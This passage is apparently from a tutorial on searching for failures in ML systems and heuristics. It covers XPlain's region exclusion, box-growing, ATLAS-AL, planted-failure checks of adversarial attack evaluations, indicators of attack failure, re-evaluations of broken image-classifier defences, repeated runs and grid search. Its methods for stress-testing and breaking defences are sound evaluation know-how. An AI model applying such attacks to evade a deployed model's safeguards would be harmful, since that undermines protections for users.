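Before the run, the tester should write down the total number of evaluations, the number per starting point, the margin that counts as a failure, and what to do after finding a failure. A tester who decides these things during the run can stop whenever it is convenient.

Many optimizers stop by default when the score has not improved for a while. In an apparently safe region, this can stop the search before it finds a failure, because the score stops improving immediately where the margin is flat, even if there is a failure region nearby. Running a fixed number of evaluations avoids this, and so does restarting from a new point whenever a run stalls, as long as the restarts count toward the same evaluation budget.

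How many times to repeat the whole search is a separate decision, which depends on its detection probability.

### Removing each failure region and searching the rest

A guided search that has found one failure tends to find the same one again. To avoid this, Karimi, Pirelli and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Heuristics With XPlain*, propose finding a failure, working out how far its region extends, excluding that region and searching what remains.

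The algorithms tested are heuristics, fast approximate algorithms that cloud operators run when the optimal algorithm would take too long. A failure is an input on which the heuristic does much worse than the optimal algorithm. An existing analyzer, MetaOpt, finds one such input by solving an optimization problem.

One example is packing balls into bins. The first-fit heuristic takes the balls in order and puts each into the first bin with enough room. MetaOpt found that it does badly on balls that fill 1%, 49%, 51% and 51% of a bin. First-fit puts the 1% and 49% balls together, which leaves 50% of that bin free. Neither of the 51% balls fits there, and they don't fit together, so first-fit needs three bins. Two are enough, because the 49% ball and one 51% ball fill a bin exactly and the other two balls fit in the second.

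Those four sizes are a single point in a four-parameter space. Balls of 3%, 48%, 51% and 52% cause the same problem, so there is a region of failures around the point. XPlain maps it as follows:

1. The analyzer finds a failure.
2. The program samples a small cube around that failure. It then tries to extend the cube one slice at a time and keeps a slice if many of the samples in it are bad. It stops when the density of bad samples has dropped in every direction.
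3. The resulting box is rough and includes some good inputs. The program fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the second ball larger than 48%?" that predicts how badly the heuristic does. The answers that lead to the original failure describe a tighter region.
4. A statistical test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, compares points in the region with points immediately outside it. XPlain reports the region only if the inside is worse with a p-value below 0.05.
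5. The program excludes the region and returns to step 1. The loop ends when the analyzer finds no more failures outside the exclusions.

The p-value was 8 × 10^−11 for the bin-packing region and 2 × 10^−60 for a region for demand pinning, a traffic-routing heuristic. These values are strong evidence that each heuristic does worse inside its region than just outside it. They don't show that every input inside is a failure, or whether other failure regions exist.

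The claim to have found everything rests on step 5, which is only as reliable as the analyzer. If an exact solver runs to completion and finds nothing, the result is close to a proof about the mathematical model of the heuristic, whereas an evolutionary search that finds nothing has only produced another null result. Most testers of neural networks have only this weaker evidence.

The search can also miss small regions if its cubes are too large. Karimi and colleagues claim to find all statistically significant regions that meet their "exploration granularity". A region much smaller than the first cube may produce so few bad samples that the test rejects it. Smaller cubes help but take longer.

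If an excluded area is too large, later rounds will miss any second failure region inside it, perhaps one with a different cause. The safe inputs inside it are also recorded as failures, so an operator may avoid them unnecessarily. By default, XPlain seems to exclude the whole rough box, including the parts that the regression tree trimmed off. Users can return those parts to the search, but then they have to limit how often the program may re-examine an area, because it could otherwise revisit an insignificant region forever.

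An optimizer can cross the faces of an excluded box or pile up against them, just as it can at the outer border. Clipping is particularly bad here because it would place candidates right next to the failures the tester has just removed. Excluded cells need their own mark on the map so that no one counts them as tested.

### Growing a box from a point that seems safe

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a parameter setting where an image classifier is right and grow a box around it for as long as the classifier stays confident in the correct label. They call a box robust if the average confidence inside it is at least 1 − ε, for a small tolerance ε, and the variance is small.

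Computing the average over a whole box would take far too many evaluations, so they estimate it from the corners. A box with n parameters has 2^n corners. Their three variants differ in what makes the box stop growing:

| Variant | What stops the growth | Cost per step, 2 parameters | Cost per step, 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | a penalty on the size of the box | 4 evaluations | 1,024 evaluations |
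| OIR_B | low confidence in a thin shell around the box | 8 evaluations | 2,048 evaluations |
| OIR_W | the same comparison, made with gradients at the corners | 4 evaluations and 4 gradients | 1,024 evaluations and 1,024 gradients |

With one parameter, the naive variant's box stops growing when the penalty weight times the width equals the confidence at the edges. In a region where the confidence is 1 everywhere, the width therefore depends only on the weight the tester chose. In the experiments, the naive boxes were usually smaller than the others and sometimes trivial. The outer-inner ratio (OIR) variants look for an actual drop in confidence, so the tester learns more from where they stop. OIR_B needs only scores, whereas OIR_W needs access to the network's gradients.

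Growing boxes takes far fewer evaluations than filling the space with a grid, and Hamdi and Ghanem say it scales well with the number of parameters. But the number of corners still doubles with each added parameter. At 800 steps, the number used in their runs, OIR_B would need about 1.6 million evaluations to grow one box with ten parameters. Their experiments varied only one or two camera angles.

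A comparison of four networks on 100 objects, using two angles, measured the average share of the space that the boxes covered. ResNet50 had the largest share, 16.79%. InceptionV3 was the most accurate of the four on ordinary images but had the smallest share, 7.92%.

Their maps of InceptionV3 also show patches where the network fails in the middle of areas where it is very confident. Hamdi and Ghanem call these patches semantic traps. They are the main problem with the method, because a method that evaluates only the corners of a box can grow the box over such a patch. In the invented example, a box from (0.05, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.45, 0.9, 0.5) would pass at all eight corners but contain the hidden cube.

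Even the exact average might not reveal the cube, which fills 0.6% of this box. If the confidence were 0 in the cube and 1 elsewhere, the average would be 0.994 and the variance about 0.006, so the box would count as robust with a tolerance of 1% on each. A grown box is therefore a reasonable guess about where the system behaves well, but the tester still has to search inside it.

### Recovering the whole set of failures

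XPlain and the box-growing method both describe a region as a box, which fits a curved or scattered failure region poorly. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, October 2026) instead trains a model to predict the score at every point of the space. The predicted failures are the points whose predicted score is above a threshold, and they can form any shape.

The program ATLAS uses part of its budget for uniform random samples, which it holds back. It fits a model to the rest of its data and uses the held-back samples to estimate the model's errors and correct for them. It then picks four small areas, two on the edge of the predicted failure region and two inside it, takes new samples there, and refits the model. The samples on the edge help locate the region's boundary more precisely, while those inside provide more examples of failures.

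Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS on three standard mathematical functions (Ackley, Rastrigin and Rosenbrock) in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions, with 650 evaluations per run. They set the threshold so that failures filled 5% of the space. The comparison was with two other methods from 2026, AP2L and TRLSE. Recall, the share of true failures that a method's model labels as failures, was highest for ATLAS in all nine settings. With the same default weights for every function, it was highest in eight. In 100 dimensions, the results were:

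| Function | AP2L recall | TRLSE recall | ATLAS recall | ATLAS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 0.1% | 10.3% | 20.8% | 60.6% |
| Rastrigin | 14.9% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 52.9% |
| Rosenbrock | 3.6% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 55.0% |

In 100 dimensions, the model misses between 59% and 81% of the failing points, so a region that it labels safe may still contain some. In 10 dimensions, it misses between 21% and 49%.

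Without the uniform samples, recall in 100 dimensions fell to 9.2%, 0.2% and 5.3% on the three functions. Including just 50 of them, 8% of the budget, raised it to 22.8%, 20.3% and 43.6%. This is a good argument for choosing some evaluations at random when retesting a neglected region, however sophisticated the rest of the search is.

On image classifiers, ATLAS was good at showing how varied the failures are but slow to find the first one. It searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures of one class that the classifier mistook for another. On handwritten digits, it succeeded for 95% of the class pairs, while two older attacks, SignHunter and BayesOpt, succeeded for all of them. BayesOpt needed an average of 36 queries to find its first failure, and ATLAS needed 164. SignHunter also found more failures per pair than ATLAS (255 against 174), but they were tightly clustered. A tester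 who only needs to know whether a region contains any failure may do better with one of the older attacks.

ATLAS outperforms AP2L and TRLSE on these benchmarks, but Gibson and colleagues didn't compare it with XPlain, CMA-Search or the growing of boxes, so it hasn't replaced those methods. The older work is dated mainly in the systems it tested. Hamdi and Ghanem used networks such as AlexNet and InceptionV3, and Madan and colleagues used ResNet18 and early transformers. Ollikka and colleagues found that some newer models perform far better on unusual poses. The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models, though the search methods still apply to any system that returns a score.

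The benchmark failures were also fairly common, which matters because a method that learns from failures can't do much until it has found one. They took up 5% of the space, so 650 uniform draws would contain about 32 of them. The hidden cube in the invented example takes up 0.0432% of its half, so 650 uniform draws from that half would contain 0.28 failures on average.

### The procedure on the invented example

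The tester sets the first parameter to run from 0 to 0.52, which overlaps the known failures by 0.02, and leaves the other two at 0 to 1. The program stretches all three ranges to the same length for the optimizer and redraws any candidate that falls outside. The budget is 7,000 evaluations:

| Purpose | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Raising the 400 cells away from the known failures to ten evaluations each | 3,960 |
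| Ten more in each of the 100 cells next to the known failures | 1,000 |
| Ten CMA-ES runs of 100 evaluations, from the lowest margins in ten different cells | 1,000 |
| Examining any failures found | 1,040 |

The random evaluations come first. Cell (1, 7, 3) gets its first ten evaluations, although nothing recorded near it had suggested a problem. The chance that at least one of these lands in the hidden cube is 91%. Suppose that two do, one of them at (0.16, 0.74, 0.35).

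One of the CMA-ES runs starts in cell (4, 2, 4), where the margin was 0.02. It moves straight into the overlap and finds a failure at (0.504, 0.24, 0.46). Every setting the tester tries between that point and the nearest failure from the first search also fails, so this failure belongs to the known region. The run still confirms that the new search can detect a failure when it reaches one.

Next, the tester grows a box around (0.16, 0.74, 0.35) in slices of 0.02. Suppose the resulting box measures 0.08 × 0.06 × 0.08. The hidden cube fills 56% of it, and the regression tree can trim most of the rest. Excluding the whole cell would have been quicker, but 78% of the cell lies outside the cube, and the search would have missed any second small failure region there. The tester then excludes the trimmed box and searches the rest of the domain again, with a new budget fixed in advance.

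In 9% of such searches, all ten evaluations in cell (1, 7, 3) would miss the cube. The CMA-ES runs would probably miss it too. If the margins around the cube are flat and well above zero, no run would start there, and a run that passed nearby would have no slope to follow towards it. The tester would then have run 7,000 new evaluations and found no new failure region, even though the cube exists.

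## Checking that the search could succeed, and repeating it

The tester could calculate the 9% chance of missing the hidden cube because most of the 7,000 new evaluations were random. This is usually impossible for a guided search, because its chance of finding a failure depends on the margins around the failure, which nobody knows in advance. But the tester can measure that chance by planting failures and counting how many the search finds.

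Researchers who attack image classifiers have a well-developed version of this check. An *attack* is a search for a small change to an image that makes the classifier get it wrong. The parameters are the pixel values, and the feasible domain is every image within a fixed distance ε of the original. A *defence* is a change to the classifier or its training meant to stop attacks. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack, so a robust accuracy of 60% means that the attack ended in a null result on 60% of the images.

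### Planting a failure in a neural network

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a test of whether an attack is strong enough to support such a figure. For each test image, they build a new classifier that certainly has a failure near that image, and they change the defended network as little as possible:

1. Draw many random variations of the image, some well inside the feasible domain and others exactly at distance ε, on its border.
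2. Run them all through every layer of the network except the last.
3. Train a new last layer that gives label 0 to the original image and the inner variations, and label 1 to the variations on the border.
4. Check that the new layer labels all of them correctly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the attack from the original evaluation, with its original settings, on the new classifier.

Every variation on the border is now a failure, because it lies in the feasible domain and gets a different label from the original image. If the attack finds no failure, it has missed one that exists. The other layers are unchanged, so anything in them that hindered the attack on the real defence should hinder it here too. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its outputs have the same range as the old ones, since some weak attacks fail when outputs are very large or very small.

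An attack passes the test if it finds a failure on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of the 11 defences whose evaluations failed.

Nobody had yet broken the other two defences. On one of them, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04. A bug in the evaluation code let the statistics in the network's normalisation layers change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze those statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The score rose to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

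The other defence, by Yang and colleagues, includes a detector that rejects suspicious images. The original attack ignored this detector. A new attack that accounted for it scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. For defences like this, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice, reversing the detector's decision the second time so that the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version, but it is unlikely to pass both.

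### Why passing the test is not enough

Two of the 13 evaluations passed the test even though they were flawed. In one case the planted failures were too easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues measure difficulty with a random attack that gets about as many tries as the real one, and here it succeeded more than 75% of the time. Planted failures can also be so hard to find that a good attack fails the test. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack then does little better than random search, it is probably weak.

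In the other case the attack worked, but the evaluation used it incorrectly. The evaluation tried to move each image away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not detect this because the modified classifier always labels the starting image correctly.

A pass shows that the search can find failures like the planted ones. Real failures may be smaller, or the scorer may not recognise them. Zimmermann and colleagues call the test a necessary condition for this reason.

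The test assesses the search, not the system, so a defence may be as strong as its developers claim even if their search fails the test. But their evaluation is no longer good evidence of that strength. A search that fails the test can still find real failures in a system, as did four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences despite scoring below 0.95.

### Finding out what went wrong

A low score on planted failures doesn't explain why the search missed them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six warning signs for attacks that follow gradients, each with a remedy:

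| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | A step with no usable derivative, or rounding errors | Approximate the derivative of that step |
| The score changes by 10% or more when the input barely changes | Randomness, or a very rough score | Average the score over many nearby inputs or random draws |
| The search passed through a failure but returned a pass | The program returns only its last point | Return the worst point found |
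| The best score was still improving in the last ten steps | Too few steps, or steps that are too small | Use more steps or larger ones |
| A stand-in for the system fails, but the system itself doesn't | The stand-in leaves out part of the system | Include every part in the search |
| The search fails even with no limit on the changes | The search is stuck where the score is flat | Use a different score |

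The first two signs indicate problems that can make a whole run useless, so Pintor and colleagues check for them on a small sample first. They check for the next three after the run, and try the unlimited search only if the attack still fails.

They found the third problem in the implementations of projected gradient descent (PGD) in the four most used Python libraries for such attacks. A tester who logs every evaluation can easily avoid it by checking the log for failures instead of relying on what the search returns.

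Pintor and colleagues then repaired several evaluations that were known to be wrong. One defence had made the gradients impossible to compute reliably, and its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. Another had faced an attack of only ten steps, and with 100 steps its robust accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. None of the signs appeared for a classifier trained on adversarial inputs, a method called *adversarial training*, and its robust accuracy stayed at 48%. But they warn that a stronger attack might succeed even when no sign appears.

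Most of the checks in Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also work for searches that don't use gradients:

- Start the search from at least ten random points, at least once, to see whether the starting point matters.
- Double the number of steps. If the search then finds more failures, it was too short.
- Enlarge the feasible domain. Every failure in the smaller domain is also in the larger one, so the success rate should never fall.
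- Remove the limits altogether. An attack on an image should then always succeed, because it can turn the image into a picture of something else.
- Try many thousands of random inputs. If they include failures that the guided search missed, the guided search needs work.

In the invented example, removing the limits means letting the first parameter go up to 1 again. The search should then find the known failures even when it starts deep inside the apparently safe half. This is a harder test than finding failures in the thin overlap at the border, where some of the evaluations land anyway. If the search can't reach failures that fill a large part of the other half, its null result in this half is very weak evidence that this half is safe.

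Carlini and colleagues stress that their list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet every item on it.

### What later re-evaluations found

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises two well-known re-evaluations of defences, many of which are now old. Researchers broke seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in one, and all 13 defences they examined in the other. Re-evaluators may choose defences they already doubt, so these figures probably overstate how often defences fail in general.

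This still happens with newer defences. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a defence that combines the predictions several layers of a network make from noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, had been 62% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. But the original evaluation code passed the planted-failure test only 60% of the time.

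Zhang and colleagues then improved the attack in stages, using 100 images:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a version with a simpler way of combining predictions, then tried on the real defence | 32.6% |
| The same, averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

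They used only known techniques, and the largest single drop came from searching a simpler version of the system.

In the first version of their own report, a bug allowed changes to the image up to ten times larger than the limit, so some of the failures were outside the feasible domain. Stanislav Fort, who helped develop the defence, found the bug. In the corrected version, the attack saves its images to disk and a separate script checks them against the original defence. Testers should check any failure they find in the same way, to confirm that the setting is inside the domain and that the system fails there again.

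Re-evaluating a defence doesn't always lower its measured robustness much. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress an image before classifying it. One, Hyperprior, did well until its robust accuracy collapsed under attacks that didn't rely on gradients computed through the defence. Another, CRDR, stayed robust across the attacks.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in classifiers trained on voting data and traces them to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. On one network, the attack failed the check that permitting a larger change should never lower the success rate.

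A similar problem affects privacy research, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that some privacy defences look good because their developers tested them with fixed attacks and settings. Different scorers can also give the same reconstructed images sharply different privacy scores.

The standard tests look much better for models that have been evaluated many times. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 robust models with a large pool of attacks, including random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong labels. It scored each attack on a scale where 100% matches the strongest result from the whole pool. With a limit on the change to each pixel value, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 models set aside for checking. It did worse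 under some other limits, with a low of 93.7%. The scale can't account for failures that every attack in the pool missed, but the scores suggest that the standard evaluation of these models was not badly wrong.

### Measuring the detection probability

Suppose the tester in the invented example also cares about failure regions smaller than the hidden cube and plants cubes of side 0.045. The tester changes the test code to report a negative margin whenever a setting falls inside a planted cube. The tester then puts one cube at a random position in the apparently safe region, runs the search, removes the cube and repeats this 50 times.

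Suppose the search finds 30 of the 50 cubes. The estimated detection probability is then

q = 30 / 50 = 0.6.

Fifty cubes give only a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.74. The estimate agrees with what random sampling would give. A cube of this size has 9.1% of the volume of a cell, so ten random evaluations in the cell find it with probability 1 − 0.909^10 ≈ 0.61.

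Random evaluations are chosen independently of earlier results, so the tester can measure their detection probability without running the system, by repeatedly drawing a full set of settings and counting how often at least one lands in the cube. A guided search needs real runs, because each result affects where it goes next.

The estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones. These cubes have sharp edges, so a guided search can't use the margins around them to detect them. It would find a cube more easily if the margins fell gradually towards it. Real failures might be of either kind, so it makes sense to plant both kinds and estimate q separately for each.

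Changing the reported margin also bypasses the scorer, so the test only measures whether the search reaches the cube. To test the scorer too, the tester has to make the system itself produce a wrong output inside the cube.

### What repeated runs can and cannot add

A detection probability of 0.6 is far below the 0.95 that Zimmermann and colleagues require, but repeating the search can make up for this. As with random draws, if k runs are independent and each has the same chance of finding a failure, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^k. For five runs:

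(1 − 0.6)^5 = 0.4^5 ≈ 0.010, or 1.0%

This becomes 5.0% at one end of the confidence interval for q and 0.1% at the other. One search misses the hidden cube 9% of the time, so two searches would both miss it 0.8% of the time.

This works for searches that draw new random settings each time. Suppose instead that a purely guided search also finds 30 of 50 planted cubes, always the ones that falling margins lead to and never the ones surrounded by flat margins. The average is still 0.6, but five runs find the same 30 cubes, so the chance of missing a cube stays at 40% however often the tester repeats the search.

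Most searches probably fall between these extremes. If a search finds half of the cubes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, the average is again 0.6, and five runs miss a cube with probability

0.5 × 0.1^5 + 0.5 × 0.7^5 ≈ 0.084, or 8.4%.

When some failures are harder to find than others, several runs together miss more than the formula predicts from the average. To check for this, the tester can run the search again on the 20 cubes it missed. If all the cubes are equally hard to find, the second run should find about 12 of them. If it finds none, more repeats of the same search are unlikely to help.

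The formula also goes wrong if all the runs share a defect. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let F mean that a failure region of the planted size exists, and N that all five runs found nothing. Then

P(F | N) = P(N | F) × P(F) / [P(N | F) × P(F) + P(N | not F) × P(not F)].

Suppose the tester thought beforehand that F had a 50% chance of being true. If there is no failure, the runs are certain to find nothing, so P(N | not F) = 1. If there is one and the five runs are independent, P(N | F) = 0.010. The two factors of 0.5 cancel:

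P(F | N) = 0.010 / (0.010 + 1) ≈ 1%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that every run has the same defect, such as a scorer that passes the wrong outputs that this failure would cause. With the defect, the runs always find nothing. Without it, they all miss with probability 1.0%, as before:

P(N | F) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.010 ≈ 0.208

P(F | N) = 0.208 / (0.208 + 1) ≈ 17%

More runs barely help, because even infinitely many would leave the probability at 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 16.7%. A different method can do much better. Suppose a second method has the same detection probability and its own 20% chance of a defect, independent of the first:

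| Searches that found nothing | Probability that a failure exists |
|---|---|
| None yet | 50% |
| One run of the first method | 34% |
| Five runs of the first method | 17.2% |
| Six runs of the first method | 16.9% |
| Five runs of the first method, one of the second | 9.8% |
| Five runs of each method | 4.2% |

After five runs of the first method, running the second once is therefore far more useful than running the first again. But this is true only if the two methods' defects are independent. If both use the same faulty scorer, switching methods won't help, and the tester needs to change the scorer.

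The 20% and the 50% are both judgements. Someone who initially put the chance of a failure at 90%, which isn't unreasonable for a new and untested defence, would still put it at 65% after five null results, allowing for the possible shared defect.

Zhang and colleagues' results point the same way. They ran each attack ten times, and AutoAttack's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.3 percentage points between runs. Changing the attack lowered it by about 50 points. (Ten runs of AutoAttack taken together might have found more failures than any one of them, but they don't report that figure.)

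Scionis and colleagues had a program divide a fixed number of queries between different attacks and restarts of the same attack. With a limit on each pixel value and 4,000 queries, it put 2,200 into first runs of three attacks and 1,800 into restarts. With 12,000 queries, it put 8,700 into restarts. So restarts are worth including, but the program added some variety first. Its rules allowed restarts only for attacks it had already chosen, but it could have put more queries into restarting one attack before adding another.

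### Five runs on 700 images

In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat directly measured the effect of repetition in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They took 700 photographs that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had labelled correctly, and attacked each one five times with different random seeds, using a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

The attack could change the pixel values by a fixed total amount in each of two feasible domains. In the wider domain, it could concentrate the change on a few values, while in the restricted domain it could change each value by at most a quarter of its range.

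| Runs | Success rate, wider domain | Success rate, restricted domain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.71% | 92.71% |
| 2 | 91.14% | 93.71% |
| 3 | 91.71% | 94.00% |
| 4 | 91.86% | 94.14% |
| 5 | 92.43% | 94.43% |

After five runs, the attack had still found no failures in the wider domain for 53 images. If every image had the same 88.71% chance of failing in each run, the second run would have raised the success rate there to 98.7%, and five runs would almost certainly have found a failure for every image. Some of the 53 may have no failures in the wider domain, but at least 18 of them, about a third, do, because the attack found failures for them in the restricted domain, and every change allowed there is also allowed in the wider domain.

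The way Shirian and colleagues combined the runs may have inflated the 18 slightly. For each image, they kept only the result with the highest loss (the score the attack is designed to raise) and checked whether it was a failure. The classifier can occasionally get the highest-loss image right and a lower-loss one wrong, so they may have discarded some failures. A tester who only wants to know whether failures exist should count a failure found in any run.

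An attack can do better with less freedom because the restriction changes the path that the optimizer takes, and here the new path was often better. The effect was larger on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where one run succeeded on 63.50% of images in the wider domain and 78.75% with a tight limit on each value. Shirian and colleagues attribute such differences to the limits of the search, since a smaller domain can't contain more failures. These results also support searching restricted domains, even in areas that a wider search has already covered.

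They also tried one 500-step run of another attack, FMN. In the restricted domain it succeeded on 95.00% of images, more than the first attack did in five runs. In the wider domain it succeeded on 90.29%, fewer than the first attack did in two runs. A new method isn't always stronger, but it may still find failures that the old one missed.

If the curve is still rising, the search has not yet found everything it can, so the tester should keep going. Once the curve is flat, this search has little left to find, but other searches might still find more. A tester can easily call a curve flat too early. In the wider domain, the second to fifth runs added 17, 4, 1 and 4 images, so a tester who stopped after the fourth run would have missed the last four images.

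If every run finds nothing, the curve stays at zero whether the region has no failures or the search cannot find them. The tester can learn more by repeating the search on each planted failure and plotting the share found. If the runs are independent and q = 0.6 for every cube, that share should rise from 60% after the first run to 84%, 94%, 97% and 99% over the next four. If it stays near 60%, the tester should use the rest of the budget for a different kind of search.

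## Grid search, and what changes when dimensions are added

In a grid search, the tester picks evenly spaced values for each parameter and runs every combination, so only the spacing determines what the search can miss. Flat or jagged margins can mislead every repeat of a guided search, but they don't affect which points a grid search tests. Grid search is therefore a good second method when a guided search has found nothing, at least when there are few parameters.

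### What a grid guarantees

Suppose the tester divides the range of each parameter into equal cells and puts one test value at the centre of each. Neighbouring values are one cell width apart, and the outermost values are half a cell width from the ends of the range, so any stretch of the range at least one cell wide contains a test value.

If a cube's edges run parallel to the axes and are at least as long as the grid spacing, the cube's range in each parameter contains a test value. The combination of those values is a grid point inside the cube. The grid therefore hits every such cube, wherever it lies, and any failure region that contains one.

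In the invented example, the hidden cube has a side of 0.06. The first parameter runs from 0 to 0.5 in the apparently safe half, and 0.5 / 0.06 = 8.3, so it needs 9 values. The other two run from 0 to 1 and need 17 values each. The whole grid has

9 × 17 × 17 = 2,601 points,

and at least one of them must land in the cube. The same number of uniform random draws would miss it with probability (1 − 0.000432)^2,601 ≈ 0.325.

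The guarantee does not cover thin regions, however far they extend in other directions. For example, 0.5 and 0.559 are neighbouring grid values of the second parameter. If the system fails whenever this parameter is between 0.505 and 0.555, all 2,601 grid points miss the failures, even though the failures fill 5% of the half, more than 100 times the volume of the hidden cube. A hundred random draws from the half would find at least one failure with probability 99.4%.

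A ball has to be larger than a cube for the grid to be certain to hit it. The points farthest from the grid points are the corners where cells meet, each half a cell diagonal from the nearest grid points. A ball centred on a corner contains no grid point unless its diameter is at least the full diagonal, which is about 0.10 in this grid. With n parameters and the same spacing in each, the diagonal is √n times the spacing, so the smallest ball that the grid is certain to hit grows with every added parameter, even if the spacing stays the same.

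### Other ways to place the points

An uneven grid has a different spacing for each parameter. If failures are 0.02 wide in the first parameter but 0.2 wide in the other two, 25 × 5 × 5 = 625 points are enough, while a spacing of 0.02 throughout would take 25 × 50 × 50 = 62,500. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested image classifiers on slightly shifted and rotated pictures, using a grid with five values for each direction of shift and 31 for the angle. A tester can find out which parameter needs the closest spacing by sweeping each one separately, at a few settings of the others, and seeing how quickly the margin changes.

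Refinement starts with a coarse grid and subdivides only the cells with low margins. Cutting each cell into three along every axis keeps the old centres in the new grid, so the tester can reuse their evaluations. In the example, a first grid with a spacing of 0.1 has only 500 points and hits a randomly placed cube of side 0.06 about 24% of the time. If the first grid misses, refinement will probably still find the cube when margins fall closer to it, but when margins are flat it will use its evaluations elsewhere, as any guided search would.

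Random draws offer no guarantee, but they don't line up as grid points do. The 2,601 grid points include only 17 values of the second parameter, while 2,601 random draws include 2,601, which is why they find thin slabs so easily. However, random draws cover the space unevenly. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues tested motion-planning software for a robot arm that draws a needle out of an eye. A grid put one test in each of 68,334 cells. A slightly larger number of random tests reached 63.78% of the cells, close to the 63.5% expected by chance, yet found 3,615 unsafe movements, compared with 3,067 for the grid. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the grid can only test its fixed points, but they ran each method only once.

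Low-discrepancy points, such as Sobol and Halton sequences, are a compromise. The *discrepancy* of a set of points is the largest difference, over all axis-aligned boxes, between the share of the points in a box and the box's share of the volume. If the discrepancy is 1%, every box with more than 1% of the volume contains a point, whatever its proportions. In the 2,601-point grid, the empty slab between neighbouring values of the first parameter takes up a ninth of the half, so the grid's discrepancy is at least 11%. A Sobol sequence of the same length has a far lower discrepancy, but it still isn't guaranteed to place a point in the hidden cube, whose share of the volume corresponds to only 1.1 of the 2,601 points.

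A grid is the better choice for finding compact failure regions of a known minimum size, while low-discrepancy or random points are better when the regions' shape is unknown. None of these placements proves anything about the settings between the points without a limit on how fast the margin can change.

### What each extra parameter costs

Suppose the system in the example has three more parameters, each from 0 to 1, which the tester held at 0.5. If a failure region also has a side of 0.06 in each of these dimensions, adding each parameter to the search multiplies the number of grid points by 17.

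| Parameters that the failure depends on | Grid points for a certain hit | Random draws for a 99% chance | Chance that a search of the first three parameters can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,601 | 10,700 | 100% |
| 4 | 44,217 | 178,000 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 751,689 | 3.0 million | 0.41% |
| 6 | 12,778,713 | 49 million | 0.026% |

At one second per evaluation, the first grid takes 43 minutes and the last takes 148 days.

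The last column of the table is about slices. Take the original three parameters and fix the third at 0.5, which leaves a two-dimensional slice and a grid of only 9 × 17 = 153 points. A randomly placed cube can start anywhere from 0 to 0.94 along the third parameter, and the slice cuts through it only if it starts between 0.44 and 0.5. The chance of that is

0.06 / 0.94 ≈ 6.4%.

The hidden cube lies between 0.3 and 0.4 along this parameter, so the slice misses it, and more evaluations inside the slice cannot find it. With three parameters fixed, the chances multiply to 0.064^3, or roughly 1 in 3,800.

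These figures assume that the failure region is narrow in every parameter. If it spans the whole range of one parameter, a search can fix that parameter at any value and still find the region. Real systems have failures of both kinds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues found that a standard classifier kept 89.8% accuracy when a grid search could only shift the digits and 71.0% when it could only rotate them. When the search could do both, accuracy fell to 26.0%. The classifier therefore misclassified at most 39.2% of the images (10.2% plus 29.0%) under shifts alone or rotations alone, but 74.0% under the combined search. At least a third of all the images failed only when the digit was both shifted and rotated, so a search that varied one at a time would have missed those failures.

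### Grids inside an image

A full grid over the pixels of an image is out of the question. A picture from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, and even two values for each would give 2^3,072 combinations. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues propose searching slices instead, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Their method, *Subspace Grid-sweep*, works like this:

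1. Take a test image and choose between one and six directions at right angles to each other. A direction is a pattern of changes to the pixels, and the chosen directions span a slice through the image.
2. Lay a grid over the slice and test every point within a fixed distance of the image. (They used a distance of 0.5, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values.)
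3. Test the same number of random points in the slice.
4. Run PGD inside the slice from 1, 10 and 20 starting points.
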